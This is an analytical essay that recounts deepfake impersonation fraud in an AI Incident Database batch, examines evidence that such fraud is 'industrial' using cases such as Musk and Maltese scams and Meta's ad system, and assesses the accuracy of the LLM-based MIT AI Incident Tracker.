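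Somebody may have profited from all three. A YouTube channel can earn advertising revenue from a fake commentator, for example, but that money comes from advertisers rather than viewers. If such revenue counted, the category could also include Incident 1262, in which a YouTube channel reportedly posted a deepfake of the Indian news presenter Rajat Sharma announcing a conflict with Bangladesh. It could also include Incident 1304, in which the appliance maker Whirlpool reportedly used altered footage of an American state senator in a Brazilian advert. The category would then cover almost any commercial use of a false likeness, which is much broader than the scams Atherton describes.

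### The resulting range

Each row of the table after the second adds incidents to the row above it.

| What counts | Change | Total | Share of 108 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the scams Atherton cites | None | 18 | 16.7% |
| AI impersonation of a particular real person, across the full list | Remove 1359; add 1285, 1287, 1338, 1339, 1355 | 22 | 20.4% |
| Real institutions as well | Add 1275, 1280 | 24 | 22.2% |
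| Invented people as well | Add 1291, 1327, 1359 | 27 | 25.0% |
| The unidentified Turkish video as well | Add 1319 | 28 | 25.9% |
| The three cases without an obvious scam as well | Add 1321, 1331, 1346 | 31 | 28.7% |

The total of 24 best matches the use of a trusted identity to get money. The last row counts every doubtful case, which makes it too broad to describe fraud, but it shows how high the number can go. The totals differ mostly because of how "impersonation" is defined; disputed facts account for little of the difference. Atherton's citations leave out seven of the 24 incidents.

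Even by the highest count, fewer than a third of the 108 incidents were impersonation for profit. Atherton's claim that fraud was the largest theme can still be true, because the largest theme doesn't have to be a majority.

### Was fraud the largest theme?

Atherton cites ten incidents under synthetic sexual imagery, his second-largest theme, compared with 18 scams. But a fair comparison requires searching the full list for both themes.

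Atherton defines the sexual-imagery theme as non-consensual sexual images and harms related to child sexual abuse material. At least three more titles clearly fit this definition. They concern a Glasgow man who allegedly made fake nudes of a former classmate (Incident 1292), a pornographic deepfake of the rapper Megan Thee Stallion (1297) and fake nude images of students in Valencia (1342). That brings the total to 13, or 12.0% of the batch.

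Another three are possible:

- Incident 1284 is a leak of nearly two million sensitive images from the AI platform Secret Desires.
- Incident 1349 concerns a dataset for training nudity detectors that allegedly contained images of abused children.
- Incident 1345 is a purported deepfake video that someone used to harass a state trooper, although the title doesn't say that it was sexual.

With all three included, the sexual imagery theme has 16 incidents, still fewer than the 17 impersonations of real people among Atherton's fraud examples, before adding any from the rest of the list. Fraud therefore ranks above sexual imagery even when the definitions favour sexual imagery. Atherton's other themes have six to eight citations each. Their vaguer boundaries make them harder to recount, but none is close to fraud on the examples he gives.

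A stronger rival to impersonation for profit is fake or altered material about politics and public events, which Atherton didn't make into a theme. The list contains 17 titles about such material or campaigns that spread it (Incidents 1258, 1262, 1264, 1273, 1283, 1302, 1320, 1322, 1330, 1331, 1333, 1334, 1336, 1340, 1346, 1357 and 1358). They include fake videos of the Louvre robbery, a false picture of Donald Trump with a walking frame and a purported broadcast announcing that an Irish presidential candidate had withdrawn. Atherton discusses three of the 17 under failures of official institutions and leaves the other 14 out of his themes.

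Seventeen is close to the 18 scams he cites, but it was counted from the full list, so it should be compared with the full-list figure of 24. Fraud still comes first, though by a smaller margin than his five themes suggest. A different grouping could produce a category larger than fraud, for instance by putting every kind of political falsehood and chatbot error under "misinformation".

The ranking also doesn't account for how many people each incident harmed. Incident 1266, for example, concerns sexual images of at least 400 children at one school in Zacatecas, Mexico.

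### When the scams took place

Atherton lists an incident date for each of the 18 scams he cites. Nine of the dates fall within the roundup's three months, and the other nine are earlier.

| Incident date | Incidents | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1276 | 1 |
| 2024 | 1260 | 1 |
| January to October 2025 | 1254, 1255, 1256, 1288, 1289, 1290, 1359 | 7 |
| November 2025 to January 2026 | 1261, 1271, 1293, 1306, 1314, 1317, 1325, 1328, 1341 | 9 |

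The oldest of the 18 is the Ottawa couple's fake Musk investment. The next oldest is a purported deepfake of the Australian mining magnate Andrew Forrest, which promoted a fraudulent cryptocurrency platform on Facebook in January 2024. Only one, the false romance with Musk, is dated January 2026.

Sixteen of the 18 examples date from the 12 months before Atherton published the post, so they are recent in the ordinary sense. But half of them did not happen in the period named in its title. The post is therefore not evidence that 18 such scams occurred in three months, and the number should not be turned into a monthly rate.

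Nine of the 24 scams in the recount, or 38%, happened before November 2025, which is similar to the share for all dated incidents in the batch (about 42%). The scams Atherton cited are slightly older as a group than the full 24 because six of the seven he didn't cite date from the three-month period.

Some of the dates are doubtful. Incident 1314 is dated 2 December 2025, when someone set up an online fundraiser for the Florida grandmother. Atherton estimates in a note on the record that the grandmother came across the video around 1 October. With that date, only eight of the 18 would fall within the period and ten would be earlier. Incident 1359 is dated 4 March 2025, when the first report about the TikTok accounts came out, so the accounts must have been active before then.

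Among the additions, the Montenegrin case has the date of a news investigation, 24 December 2025, although the firms reportedly behind it had used fake endorsements since 2021. The Phantom Hacker record, by contrast, appears to be dated two years too early. Its date is October 2023, when the FBI first warned about the scam, but it is in the database because fraudsters allegedly added AI to the scam, and those reports date from autumn 2025.

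## What is the evidence that the fraud is "industrial"?

Calling fraud "industrial" can mean that fraudsters attempt it in very large volume, or that they reuse a working method, divide the labour among specialists and keep each attempt cheap. A gang of ten people could work in the second way without adding much to a country's total fraud.

The "fraud stack" that Atherton describes in the February roundup is industrial mainly in the second sense. The records and the news reports behind them support parts of his argument well, especially his point that scammers reuse scripts. But much of the best evidence comes from outside the 108 incidents, and some of it concerns scams without deepfakes.

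### Five Musk scams, four methods

Only two of the five records involving Elon Musk clearly follow the same script, although the five together look like the most obvious case of a reused template.

In the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1276* (2025), the Ottawa couple saw a Musk video in early October 2023 and submitted their contact details. Scammers then phoned daily for weeks, demanded more money and gained remote access to the couple's computer. When the couple tried to withdraw money in late November, a scammer became hostile. *Incident 1325* concerns two Canadians who reportedly lost a combined $2.3 million to a similar scheme, which showed profits on fake dashboards and blocked withdrawals. According to BrokersView's *Canadian Investor Loses $1.7 Million in Cryptocurrency Scam* (2026), one of them, a woman in Ontario, first paid $250 and heard two days later that she had earned $30.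 She later took out a second mortgage to invest more.

The other three records describe different uses of Musk's face. The Florida man in *Incident 1306* had commented in a Facebook group about a Musk car giveaway, and fraudsters told him he had won a car and $100,000. According to ClickOrlando's *Elon Musk giveaway scheme steals $45,000 from Florida couple* (2025), he received a personalised video from "Musk" and paid $7,500 for shipping. When he doubted a later investment offer, the fraudsters sent another video of "Musk" asking for his trust, and he paid nearly $37,000 more. Moneywise's *My 80-year-old mom is convinced she's dating Elon Musk* (2026) describes Incident 1328, in which a fake Musk posed as a boyfriend and said he needed gift cards because the government had frozen his assets. In *Incident 1317*, a fake Musk promoted a 17-hour diabetes cure. That record names no buyer, and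 its only source is an article about a rapper who believed the video.

The use of the same face in several scams is therefore weak evidence that one operation ran them. But individual scripts do recur outside the batch. AARP's *Criminals Are Using Elon Musk’s Image to Promote Bogus Investments, Fake Products* describes a victim who reportedly lost $6,000 to a fake Musk who promised a car and asked the victim to pay for transporting it, almost the same story as the Florida case. PolitiFact examined another Musk diabetes video, altered from a real podcast interview, that sent viewers to a fake Fox News page with apparently artificial testimonials.

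Some of these methods don't depend on deepfakes. Engadget's *Facebook scammers want you to think Elon Musk can cure diabetes* notes that the news agency AFP had documented similar supplement adverts a year earlier, and treats the fake Musk as a new addition to an old scam. Gizmodo describes fraudsters who pose as Musk in conversation and introduce other characters, such as his mother, to vouch for an investment.

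### One script, many faces in Malta

The two Maltese cases are better evidence of a template because the reports describe the scams in detail. MaltaToday's *Woman lost her entire lifesavings in deepfake scam featuring Robert Abela* reports the testimony of the victim in Incident 1289, who saw a video of the prime minister on Facebook in July 2025. She also saw similar videos of a former prime minister, a former opposition leader and the president of the European Commission, all promoting the same scheme.

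What happened next took more work than making a video:

1. The woman left her phone number and almost immediately received a call from a UK number. The caller persuaded her to invest €250.
2. A supposed adviser, "Maria Lipinski", contacted her every day on Telegram. An online platform showed her false profits of around €30 a day.
3. She handed €25,000 in cash to a courier in a town square.
4. The fraudsters said her funds were frozen and demanded more. Someone who claimed to work for the financial company Euroclear threatened her with legal action.

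She lost €53,250 in all. Her daughter thought that ChatGPT had generated the messages and emails, so the scammers may have used AI after the first video too. But people met her to collect the cash, and she never saw the adviser on a video call. The number of roles suggests that several people divided the work, although one person could have played several of the roles by phone and text.

Police gave the woman €10,000 in fake notes and arrested a 24-year-old Ukrainian who accepted the package. The accused has pleaded not guilty to charges that include fraud, money laundering and participation in organised crime, according to MaltaToday's *Woman arraigned after several scammed by AI video featuring Robert Abela*. The title of *Incident 1289* describes Abela as "Reportedly Deepfaked by a Ukrainian National", but neither MaltaToday article reports any evidence that the accused made the video.

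Incident 1290 followed three months later, within hours of Malta's budget being announced. Times of Malta's *Deepfake scam articles impersonate ministers after Budget Day* (2025) describes fake interviews, made to look like the newspaper's own, that promoted a trading platform called NethertoxAGENT. Some included a deepfake of the minister Silvio Schembri with a passable imitation of his voice. The fraudsters added testimonials from real financial experts, with their genuine photographs, and the logos of local companies. They also made mistakes, such as using the web address sicilyunwrapped.com and presenting a photo of a Labour MP as "Claire", a 45-year-old shopkeeper.

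The offers in the two cases are very similar. In the first, the fraudsters asked for €250 and promised €1,000 a week. In the second, they asked for €215 and promised €850. The Ontario woman's first payment was $250. The fake news page and testimonials also match what PolitiFact found behind the Musk diabetes video. Fraudsters probably didn't come up with all of this independently, so the reuse of a script is well documented, even if nobody knows how the script spread.

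### Adverts on Meta's platforms

Atherton relies on Incident 1268 for the advertising part of the "stack". The incident's main source is a November 2025 investigation by Jeff Horwitz of Reuters, based on internal Meta documents. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* page reprints the investigation with several later stories.

According to the documents, Meta projected in late 2024 that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from adverts for scams and banned goods. It also estimated that its platforms showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam adverts a day. An advert shown to a million people counts a million times in that figure. The estimate is evidence of industrial volume, but it covers scam adverts of every kind, not just those that use deepfakes.

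The documents also describe how Meta's advertising system helps fraudsters. Meta banned an advertiser only if its software estimated at least a 95% chance of fraud, and it charged suspected fraudsters below that threshold more for their adverts. People who clicked on a scam advert were likely to see more of them, because Meta personalises adverts to each user's interests. This is close to Atherton's point that deepfakes slot into "ad targeting and optimization".

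Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that the documents gave "a selective view". He called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive", saying it counted many legitimate adverts, but declined to give a corrected figure. Stone also said that user reports of scam adverts had fallen by 58% in 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam advertising in 2025. He said the higher charges were meant to make suspicious advertisers less competitive.

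Neither side's figures count deepfakes separately. The closest category is adverts that "present higher legal risk", including those that falsely claim to represent a public figure or a consumer brand. Meta earned $3.5 billion from these every six months, according to a November 2024 document. But the category also includes adverts with other signs of deceit, and a fraudster can impersonate a brand without a deepfake by copying its logo.

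Incident 1268 has a weak connection to deepfakes. The one victim in its description is a Canadian air force recruiter whose hacked Facebook account promoted a cryptocurrency scam to her friends. Reuters explains that Meta calls such scams "organic" because they don't involve paid adverts. The record also includes a report about a man in Somerset who lost £140,000 after seeing a deepfake of the consumer champion Martin Lewis. However, that report is from 2026, and the man's own record, Incident 1509, dates from between May and July, so Atherton probably didn't have the report when he wrote the roundup.

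Better evidence was available. Incident 1223, which predates the February batch, covers purported deepfake adverts on Facebook that impersonated Donald Trump, Musk and other public figures to promote fraudulent rebates. It lists two advertisers, RFY News Group and Relief Eligibility Center. Reuters also reported that AI-made celebrity endorsements were among the scam adverts that upset Japanese regulators in 2024. Together, these show that fraudsters put deepfakes into paid adverts, but not how often they do so.

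The later Reuters stories also describe a trade in access to Meta's advertising. In China, Meta sells most of its adverts through 11 large agencies, which let smaller agencies use their accounts. Consultants whom Meta hired to study the market found "ad optimization specialists" who exploited weaknesses in its enforcement and created adverts for scams and banned goods. Other firms sold tools that made fraudulent adverts look harmless. AI tools generated fake documents in case Meta tried to verify an advertiser, a use that has little to do with imitating famous people. The fraud is industrial in the second sense, because separate businesses supply different parts of the process.

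### How much does an attempt cost?

Atherton says that deepfakes "can be produced at low cost" but gives no price. In the Florida story, Kieran Human of the security company ThreatLocker told ClickOrlando that a 30- to 60-second clip of someone speaking is enough to make a video, and that the work takes minutes. This is an expert's estimate rather than a test result, and it doesn't include a price either.

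Horwitz tested the cost of distribution himself. In November 2025, he built a flimsy website for a made-up cryptocurrency business and contacted three agencies that resell access to Meta advertising accounts. He told them he intended to break Meta's rules. All three agreed to work with him for a signup fee of $30 or less and a share of his spending, and each set up an account within hours of payment.

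Horwitz planned to buy about $300 worth of adverts offering a 10% weekly return. They reached more than 20,000 people in the United States, Europe, India and Brazil, and brought in more than three dozen inquiries. If he spent the full $300 and paid $30 for each account, each inquiry cost him at most about $11, before the agencies' commission. The Maltese victim's loss would pay for roughly 5,000 inquiries at that price, so a fraudster can recover the cost of the adverts even if nearly everyone who responds sends no money.

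The comparison leaves out labour. Horwitz told the people who responded that he was a reporter, but a fraudster would then have had to persuade them, which took weeks of daily phone calls in Ottawa. Producing and showing the advert may be the cheapest part of the scam. If so, a cheaper deepfake would reduce the total cost only slightly.

The experiment is also some evidence for Atherton's claim that fraudsters adjust their material in response to clicks. Meta's software offered Horwitz ten AI-generated variants of his advert, with new text and people of different ethnicities. The software would have run them all and directed his money to those that performed best. He declined, partly because some of the new claims were false. A fraudster who accepted would get the feedback loop Atherton describes without building anything. But Horwitz's advert contained no deepfake, and his experiment shows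 only that the tool is available.

### Rings, platforms and 15,500 domains

Four later database entries describe organisation more directly. Three appear in Atherton's August 2026 roundup. The fourth, Incident 1824, is about a Taiwanese romance scam for which prosecutors indicted 57 people in September 2026.

| Incident | What AI did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 1486: an investment scam network with 15,500 domains | Provided the theme of the scam | Reportedly used Keitaro software to hide the scam |
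| 1588: a forced scamming operation in Myanmar | Purportedly powered the "KT" platform | Made a trafficked worker take part |
| 1589: scam networks linked to $75 million in proceeds | Purportedly powered the "007TG" platform | Reportedly used the platform in their scams |
| 1824: a Taiwanese romance scam ring | Changed callers' voices | Chatted, made calls, went on dates and collected money |

Incident 1486 is the best evidence of mass production, because setting up its 15,500 web domains required planning. The network used cloaking, showing a harmless page to some visitors, such as an advertising platform's reviewers, and the scam to others. But "AI-themed" describes what the fraudsters claimed to sell, and a network can advertise an AI trading system without using AI to make the adverts. The record is therefore stronger evidence of industrial fraud than of industrial *deepfake* fraud.

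Atherton's title for Incident 1589 refers to "networks" in the plural, which suggests that separate groups used the same software platform. That would be real shared infrastructure. However, the titles for both platforms apply "purportedly" to the AI, and neither mentions deepfakes. Incident 1588 also involved a trafficked worker, so even a supposedly automated operation may depend on forced labour.

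The Taiwanese case is the most detailed. According to Focus Taiwan's *57 indicted over NT$900 million voice-cloning romance scam* (2026), prosecutors allege that a married couple ran the ring from 2022 and defrauded more than 20,000 people of at least NT$900 million (about US$28 million), or around US$1,400 per victim. The ring had teams for "lead generation", "new customers", "public relations" and "returning customers". The lead generation team created dating profiles, and the new customers team posed as the women in chats and sold victims small items such as fish oil. Other members developed the romances by message and asked for larger gifts and money. Women from the public relations team met the men in person, as TaiwanPlus' *Prosecutors Indict 57 in AI-Powered Fake Voice Romance Scam* also reports.

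An engineer allegedly wrote the AI voice-changing software, which let other members sound like these women on the phone. One woman could therefore have many relationships at once while colleagues spoke for her. Almost everything else in the operation was management, with leaders holding monthly performance reviews and allegedly ordering physical punishment for members who missed their targets. If the prosecutors are right, the ring was industrial in both senses. However, it didn't use celebrity endorsements or advertising funnels, so the case doesn't confirm the particular process described in the February roundup.

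In another Taiwanese case, one group supplied others. The day after the roundup came out, the Taipei Times (2026) reported on a ring that created social media accounts to sell to "fraud factories" abroad. Police seized 320 smartphones and six computers. Local media called the ring the first found in Taiwan to use both deepfakes and Starlink, the satellite internet service.

The February batch itself includes an organised South Korean ring, recorded in *Incident 1291*. This incident is better evidence of an organised workforce than most of the records Atherton cites under fraud.

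### One group, a shared kit or imitation?

Similar scams may come from one group, from several groups that bought the same kit of templates and software, or from fraudsters who copied adverts they saw online. The first two explanations would support the idea of an industry with common infrastructure, but fraudsters could copy adverts without being part of any organisation.

The records rarely show which of these explanations is correct. *Incident 1290* lists the people behind the scheme as "Scammers", "NethertoxAGENT scammers" and "Scammers in Malta", which would be equally accurate under any of the three. Editors have linked it to Incident 1289 as a similar incident, but neither record gives evidence of a common operator. In an earlier case, Incident 935, someone reportedly used a deepfake of Abela and a Maltese journalist to promote a fraudulent investment.

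A shared brand name is slightly better evidence of a single operation than a shared face. Incident 1236 contains 24 reports on an investment scam called "Quantum AI", and lists Rishi Sunak, David Beckham and Martin Lewis among those harmed. The same name appears in the Andrew Forrest case of January 2024, which is in the February batch, and in Incident 1549, which involves the Irish prime minister and dates from June 2026. A single operation could have used the name throughout, but fraudsters can also copy each other's brands, and a name that already circulates widely may be attractive to steal.

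Technical traces can help, but they may not show who is behind a scam. Ken Gamble, a cybercrime investigator, told AAP FactCheck for *The fake political news pages fooling countless Aussies* that a marketing platform or domain linked to a page doesn't show who runs it, since anyone can use such tools. He was talking about political pages, but the same applies to scams that share Keitaro or a reseller's advertising account. Maltese investigators told MaltaToday that even after identifying the AI tool behind a video, they still have to find the account and then its owner, who is usually abroad.

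The separate components of Atherton's "industrial fraud stack" are therefore well documented. Fraudsters can rent advertising accounts, hide their pages and reuse a script that works, and some have teams of callers and couriers. He interprets the scams in his batch as generally using these components together as a system. That is plausible, and Incident 1289 fits it fairly well, but most of the records describe the video and the loss and little of the operation in between. Even in Malta, police reached their suspect through a cash handover, and the reports don't identify anyone as the maker of the videos.

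## What does automatic classification of the whole database add?

The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to sort the AI Incident Database's records into fixed categories, so it can show how fraud compares with the other incidents editors have collected. Its developer, Simon Mylius, told the Guardian in February 2026 that "frauds, scams and targeted manipulation" had been the largest category in 11 of 12 months. That is probably true, and is better evidence of a persistent pattern than a single batch of 108 incidents. But the category is much broader than deepfake fraud, and the largest category may still account for less than half of incidents.

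### How the tracker classifies an incident

Mylius built the tool while he was a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and it is now part of the MIT AI Risk Initiative. His main motive was scale, because people cannot carefully classify every incident if the number of reports keeps growing. He also wanted to be able to apply a new taxonomy to old incidents without starting again by hand. As Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, described it, the process has four steps:

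1. The software sends the model all the raw reports attached to an incident, with written instructions.
2. The model summarises the incident and lists the harms. It then assigns a risk domain, a subdomain and causes, such as whether a human or an AI was responsible and whether the harm was intentional.
3. In a separate request, the model rates the severity of each harm. This time it receives only the structured list of harms, because Mylius found that commentary in the news reports led to mistakes.
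4. The software stores the results with a short justification for each decision, so that a person can investigate a label that looks wrong.

The model must assign each incident a single domain and a single subdomain, even when several fit. For example, a fraudster who seduces a victim with an invented face and then threatens to publish intimate pictures has committed at least two kinds of abuse, but the incident gets only one label.

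In the database's own records, a fraud against 5,000 investors can have the same labels as a fraud against one. The severity ratings could fill that gap, but they were the least reliable part of the early tool. Mylius's spot-checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. He advised readers to treat any trends as "illustrative" until he had done more work.

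A model can also estimate how many separate harms each record contains. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) tried this in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* with a different program, which looked for conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. It found 12 matching incidents for 2025 and estimated that they contained 10,014 to 110,025 harms. Most of the 12 were single cases or safety tests, so a few composite records must account for nearly all of the total. A similar count of fraud victims would probably depend just as heavily on a few records like the Swedish one.

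### What belongs in subdomain 4.3

Mylius cited subdomain 4.3 of the MIT taxonomy, which covers cheating, blackmail and sexual imagery as well as scams. Under the definition on the AI Incident Database's website, all of these involve using AI "to gain a personal advantage over others". A fraudster can impersonate a "trusted or fake individual", so invented people count too.

This definition does not require a deepfake. *The AI risk repository* (2024), the paper that introduced the taxonomy, mentions deepfakes under 4.3 mainly as a means of blackmail, humiliation and harassment. It also lists fraudulent websites that criminals build with an AI assistant's help, which need no fake face or voice.

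The table compares the definition with impersonation for profit, using incidents from the February batch. The last column shows where each case seems to belong based on the wording, though the model may have labeled it differently.

| Incident | Impersonation for profit? | Subdomain 4.3? |
|---|---|---|
| Fake Elon Musk investment scheme (1276) | Yes | Yes |
| Phishing emails in the name of Australian government services (1275) | Yes, without a deepfake | Yes |
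| Invented female trader who took a man's bitcoin (1327) | No | Yes, as a "fake individual" |
| AI-assisted cheating in South Korean university exams (1270) | No | Yes, as cheating |
| Fake nude images of a former classmate (1292) | No | Yes, as sexual imagery |
| Campaign deepfake of Senator Jon Ossoff (1264) | No | Probably not; 4.1 covers political manipulation |

The difference is large enough to change the result. The batch contains 24 cases of impersonation for profit, or 22% of its incidents. Adding the cases with invented people and the unidentified Turkish video brings the count to 28. Adding the 13 clear cases of sexual imagery and the exam cheating brings it to 42, or 39% of the batch, though none of the added cases is an impersonation scam.

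The sexual imagery is the most uncertain part of that total. Subdomain 1.2, on exposure to toxic content, includes pornography and child sexual abuse material, so the model could reasonably put fake nudes of school pupils there instead. If it did so every time, subdomain 4.3 would have 29 incidents, or 27%. A monthly ranking could therefore depend on how the model classifies one recurring kind of case.

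Some deepfakes also fall outside subdomain 4.3, as the Ossoff video probably does. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counted 296 deepfake incidents in the database between March 2017 and September 2025. At about the same time, the tracker had 329 incidents in 4.3. The similar totals are a coincidence, since each group includes incidents that don't belong in the other.

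The tracker also records the main purpose of each AI system, so users can narrow the category by filtering the charts by both risk and purpose. The most common purpose is deepfake video generation, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative. Filtering for 4.3 and deepfake video would remove the exam cheating and most phishing emails, but it would keep sexual videos and miss scams that used only a cloned voice. The result would still be closer to deepfake fraud than the category in the Guardian's article.

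### The tracker's totals

The best-known figures come from the MIT AI Risk Initiative's undated *Risk Classification Overview*, which places 329 of 426 malicious-actor incidents, or 77%, in subdomain 4.3. It also attributes 35% of the full dataset to malicious actors, which implies a total of about 1,200 incidents. Abraham and colleagues report that the database had 1,200 incidents on 13 October 2025, all classified by Mylius's tool, so the figures probably date from that autumn.

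The 988 classifications on the AI Incident Database's website are an older set, which must predate October 2025 even though the page was online in 2026. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* now gives a total of 1,600 on the tracker's front page. That total dates from the summer of 2026 or later, because incident numbers reached 1618 at the end of July 2026 (AI Incident Database, 2026).

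| Probable date of the data | Incidents classified | Malicious actors | Subdomain 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before October 2025 | 988 | 283 (29%) | 193 (20%) |
| Autumn 2025 | About 1,200 | 426 (35%) | 329 (about 27%) |
| Summer 2026 or later | 1,600 | Largest domain, no number given | "Vast majority" of the domain |

In the oldest set, subdomain 4.3 was the second largest, behind 7.3, lack of capability or robustness (for example, a system that fails in unfamiliar conditions), which had 253 incidents. By autumn 2025, 4.3 alone had more incidents than any entire domain outside its own, the largest of which had 22% of incidents.

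The number of frauds rose by 136 in a few months, from 193 to 329, but some of that rise may come from changes in how the model classified older incidents. Domain 7, which covers AI failures, grew only from 261 incidents in the oldest set to about 270 in the next, while the whole dataset grew by more than 200. Editors were still adding plenty of chatbot errors and driverless car accidents, so the model probably moved some older incidents out of domain 7 when Mylius ran it again. He wrote in 2025 that the tool used the latest version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, and a new version can give a different answer to the same instructions.

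### Largest in 11 of 12 months

The public charts group incidents by year, and the text beside them gives no monthly shares. Readers can therefore tell from the Guardian's figure which category came first each month, but not by how much.

The largest of 24 subdomains must contain at least one twenty-fourth of the incidents, or just over 4%. In practice it will contain more, because some subdomains are nearly empty. In the oldest set of totals, for example, subdomain 7.3 was the largest, with 26%. Atherton's largest category in May 2026 had only a fifth of the incidents in its batch.

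The margin can also be as small as one incident. The February batch averaged 36 incidents a month. In a month of that size, 4.3 could come first with nine incidents while the next subdomain had eight. Changing one label could then produce a tie.

The yearly figures suggest that subdomain 4.3 usually led by more than this. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's overview attributes 57% of 2025 incidents to malicious actors. If 77% of those were in 4.3, as in the full dataset, the subdomain had about 44% of that year's incidents. Its share could have been higher, but not above 57%, because 4.3 is part of the malicious-actor domain. It most likely had a large minority of incidents over the year, and perhaps a majority in some months.

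Category 4.3 came first in 11 of the 12 months, which also makes it very unlikely that it was tied with a rival overall. If 4.3 and one rival had been equally likely to come first each month, 4.3 would have come first at least 11 times in about 0.3% of years. Mylius's calculation is therefore good evidence that the category's lead was steady.

A category with 44% of incidents every month would come first every month even if the number of incidents fell by half, so coming first is not evidence that the category was growing. The tracker's separate claim about growth is that the share in 4.3 rose every year from 2021 to 2025, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative.

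Anyone reproducing the monthly result would also need to know whether Mylius grouped incidents by when they happened or by when they entered the database. Editors add many incidents months after they happen, so the choice could move a lot of them to a different month. The charts link to lists of individual incidents, which would make a recount possible, but the labels may have changed since February.

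### The June 2026 pilot

When Mylius gave his figure to the Guardian, nobody had published a systematic comparison between the tracker and human reviewers. Two weeks earlier, Booth (2026) had reported an eightfold rise in malicious-actor incidents since 2022 in TIME's *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, but wrote that the method had "yet to be fully validated".

The first such comparison appeared on 30 June, in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026). Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently classified ten incidents, using the same reports and instructions as the model. They then discussed their disagreements and agreed on a label for each rating. The researchers compared the ratings of eight models with these agreed labels. One of the eight was Claude Sonnet 4, which the tracker used at the time.

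For subdomains, the measure was *exact match*, the percentage of incidents for which two raters chose the same category. This suits subdomains because they have no natural order (4.3 is not "more" than 4.1).

For severity and legal risk, whose ratings have an order, the researchers also used *quadratic weighted kappa*. This measure squares the distance between two ratings, so confusing a 1 with a 4 counts nine times as much as confusing a 2 with a 3. It then adjusts for the agreement expected by chance. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative score means worse than chance.

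The reviewers often disagreed with each other. Their kappa was 0.31 for harm severity, which researchers conventionally call "fair", and 0.56 for the EU AI Act's risk levels. Four of the eight models had negative scores on the AI Act levels. A severity score from the tracker is therefore a weak basis for ranking frauds, even when the model does as well as a person.

The subdomain results were better. The models that fell short of the human baseline (the rate at which the two reviewers had agreed before their discussion) did so by about ten percentage points, which is one incident out of ten. The researchers rightly treated differences of one or two incidents as noise.

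Ten incidents are also too few to estimate a model's accuracy precisely. If a model matched the consensus on eight of them, a standard 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy would run from about 44% to 97%. A model with 44% accuracy would mislabel more than half of the database.

The pilot contained even less evidence about fraud. The researchers chose one incident from each of the seven domains and a second from each of the three most common, so only two of the ten came from the malicious-actor domain. At most two could have belonged in 4.3, far too few to show whether the model consistently puts sexual imagery there or confuses scams with political manipulation.

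A model can also meet the human baseline while doing worse than the average reviewer. Suppose the reviewers agreed on the subdomain for seven of ten incidents and settled the other three by adopting one person's answer. Each reviewer would then match the consensus on 8.5 incidents on average, but a model would need to match it on only seven to meet the baseline.

After the first round, the researchers added five clarifications to the instructions about the AI Act. Claude Opus 4.6 then met or exceeded the baseline on all five taxonomies. It had previously scored slightly below the baseline on subdomains, but the clarifications did not concern subdomains, so that improvement may well have been chance. The researchers also developed the new instructions on the same ten incidents they used to test them. They acknowledged this problem and planned to set aside other human-reviewed incidents for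 later checks.

Opus 4.6 was the most consistent model, giving the same answer 94% of the time on average when the researchers ran it three times on each incident. Consistency helps with comparisons between months, but a consistent model can still make the same mistake every time. Random errors would tend to spread incidents among the subdomains and reduce the lead of subdomain 4.3, while a bias toward classifying borderline cases as 4.3 would increase it. The pilot was too small to detect such a bias.

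### What has followed the pilot

The MIT researchers planned to run a study with more incidents, then reclassify the entire database with a better model and revised instructions. According to some of the tracker's current pages, it agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, and an article on this is "forthcoming". But according to the front page, the team still has not completed a systematic validation study. No larger set of results has appeared, so the ten incidents remain the published evidence for the tracker's accuracy.

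Studies of other material suggest that the approach is reasonable. *Unmitigated?* (2026) used GPT-5.2 to find AI risks in company documents and label them with the same taxonomy of 24 risk subdomains. The model agreed with human coders on whether a passage acknowledged any risk at a kappa of 0.64 to 0.88, compared with 0.43 to 0.72 between the humans. But answering that yes-or-no question is much easier than choosing among 24 subdomains for a complicated news story.

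The *RiskNet* (2026) dataset shows what a larger check might look like. Two experts reviewed the labels for each of 2,285 AI incidents from the news, and a third person resolved their disagreements. The two experts' agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.74, but they started from labels suggested by a language model, which may have raised their agreement. The dataset has its own taxonomy, so its results can't be used to correct the tracker's count of 4.3.

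## Can a database of news reports show that deepfake fraud is rising?

A database of news reports can't show by itself that deepfake fraud is rising, because the number of records depends not only on how much fraud there is but also on how often people recognise AI, how often journalists report the case and how many reports an editor has time to add. The AI Incident Database's recent batches don't show a rise anyway. By one counting rule, scams that used AI to impersonate a real person made up about 28% of the new incident IDs in February and March 2025, and about 14% in May to July 2026. For the same reasons, this fall doesn't show by itself that fraud is declining.

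### From a fraud to a record

A deepfake fraud has to pass three steps to enter the database. Somebody, such as the victim or a police officer, must recognise that the fraudster used AI. A journalist or another public source must then report the case, and an editor must find the report and process it. The number of records is therefore roughly:

records = frauds × share recognised × share reported × share processed

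Each share applies only to the frauds that passed the step before. In an invented example, fraudsters commit 10,000 deepfake frauds in a year. Victims and police recognise AI in 20% of them, which leaves 2,000. News outlets report 2% of those, or 40, and editors process half of the 40, so the database gains 20 records. If the only change the following year is that editors process all 40 reports, the database gains twice as many records even though the amount of fraud is the same.

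The table adds two more invented cases.

| Case (all numbers invented) | Frauds | Recognised | Reported | Processed | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10,000 | 20% | 2% | 50% | 20 |
| Editors process every report | 10,000 | 20% | 2% | 100% | 40 |
| Fraud doubles, but journalists lose interest | 20,000 | 20% | 1% | 50% | 20 |
| All three shares double | 10,000 | 40% | 4% | 100% | 160 |

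In the third case, fraud doubles but the count stays flat, because news outlets report a smaller share of scams once they become routine. In the last case, the number of records increases eightfold with no change in fraud.

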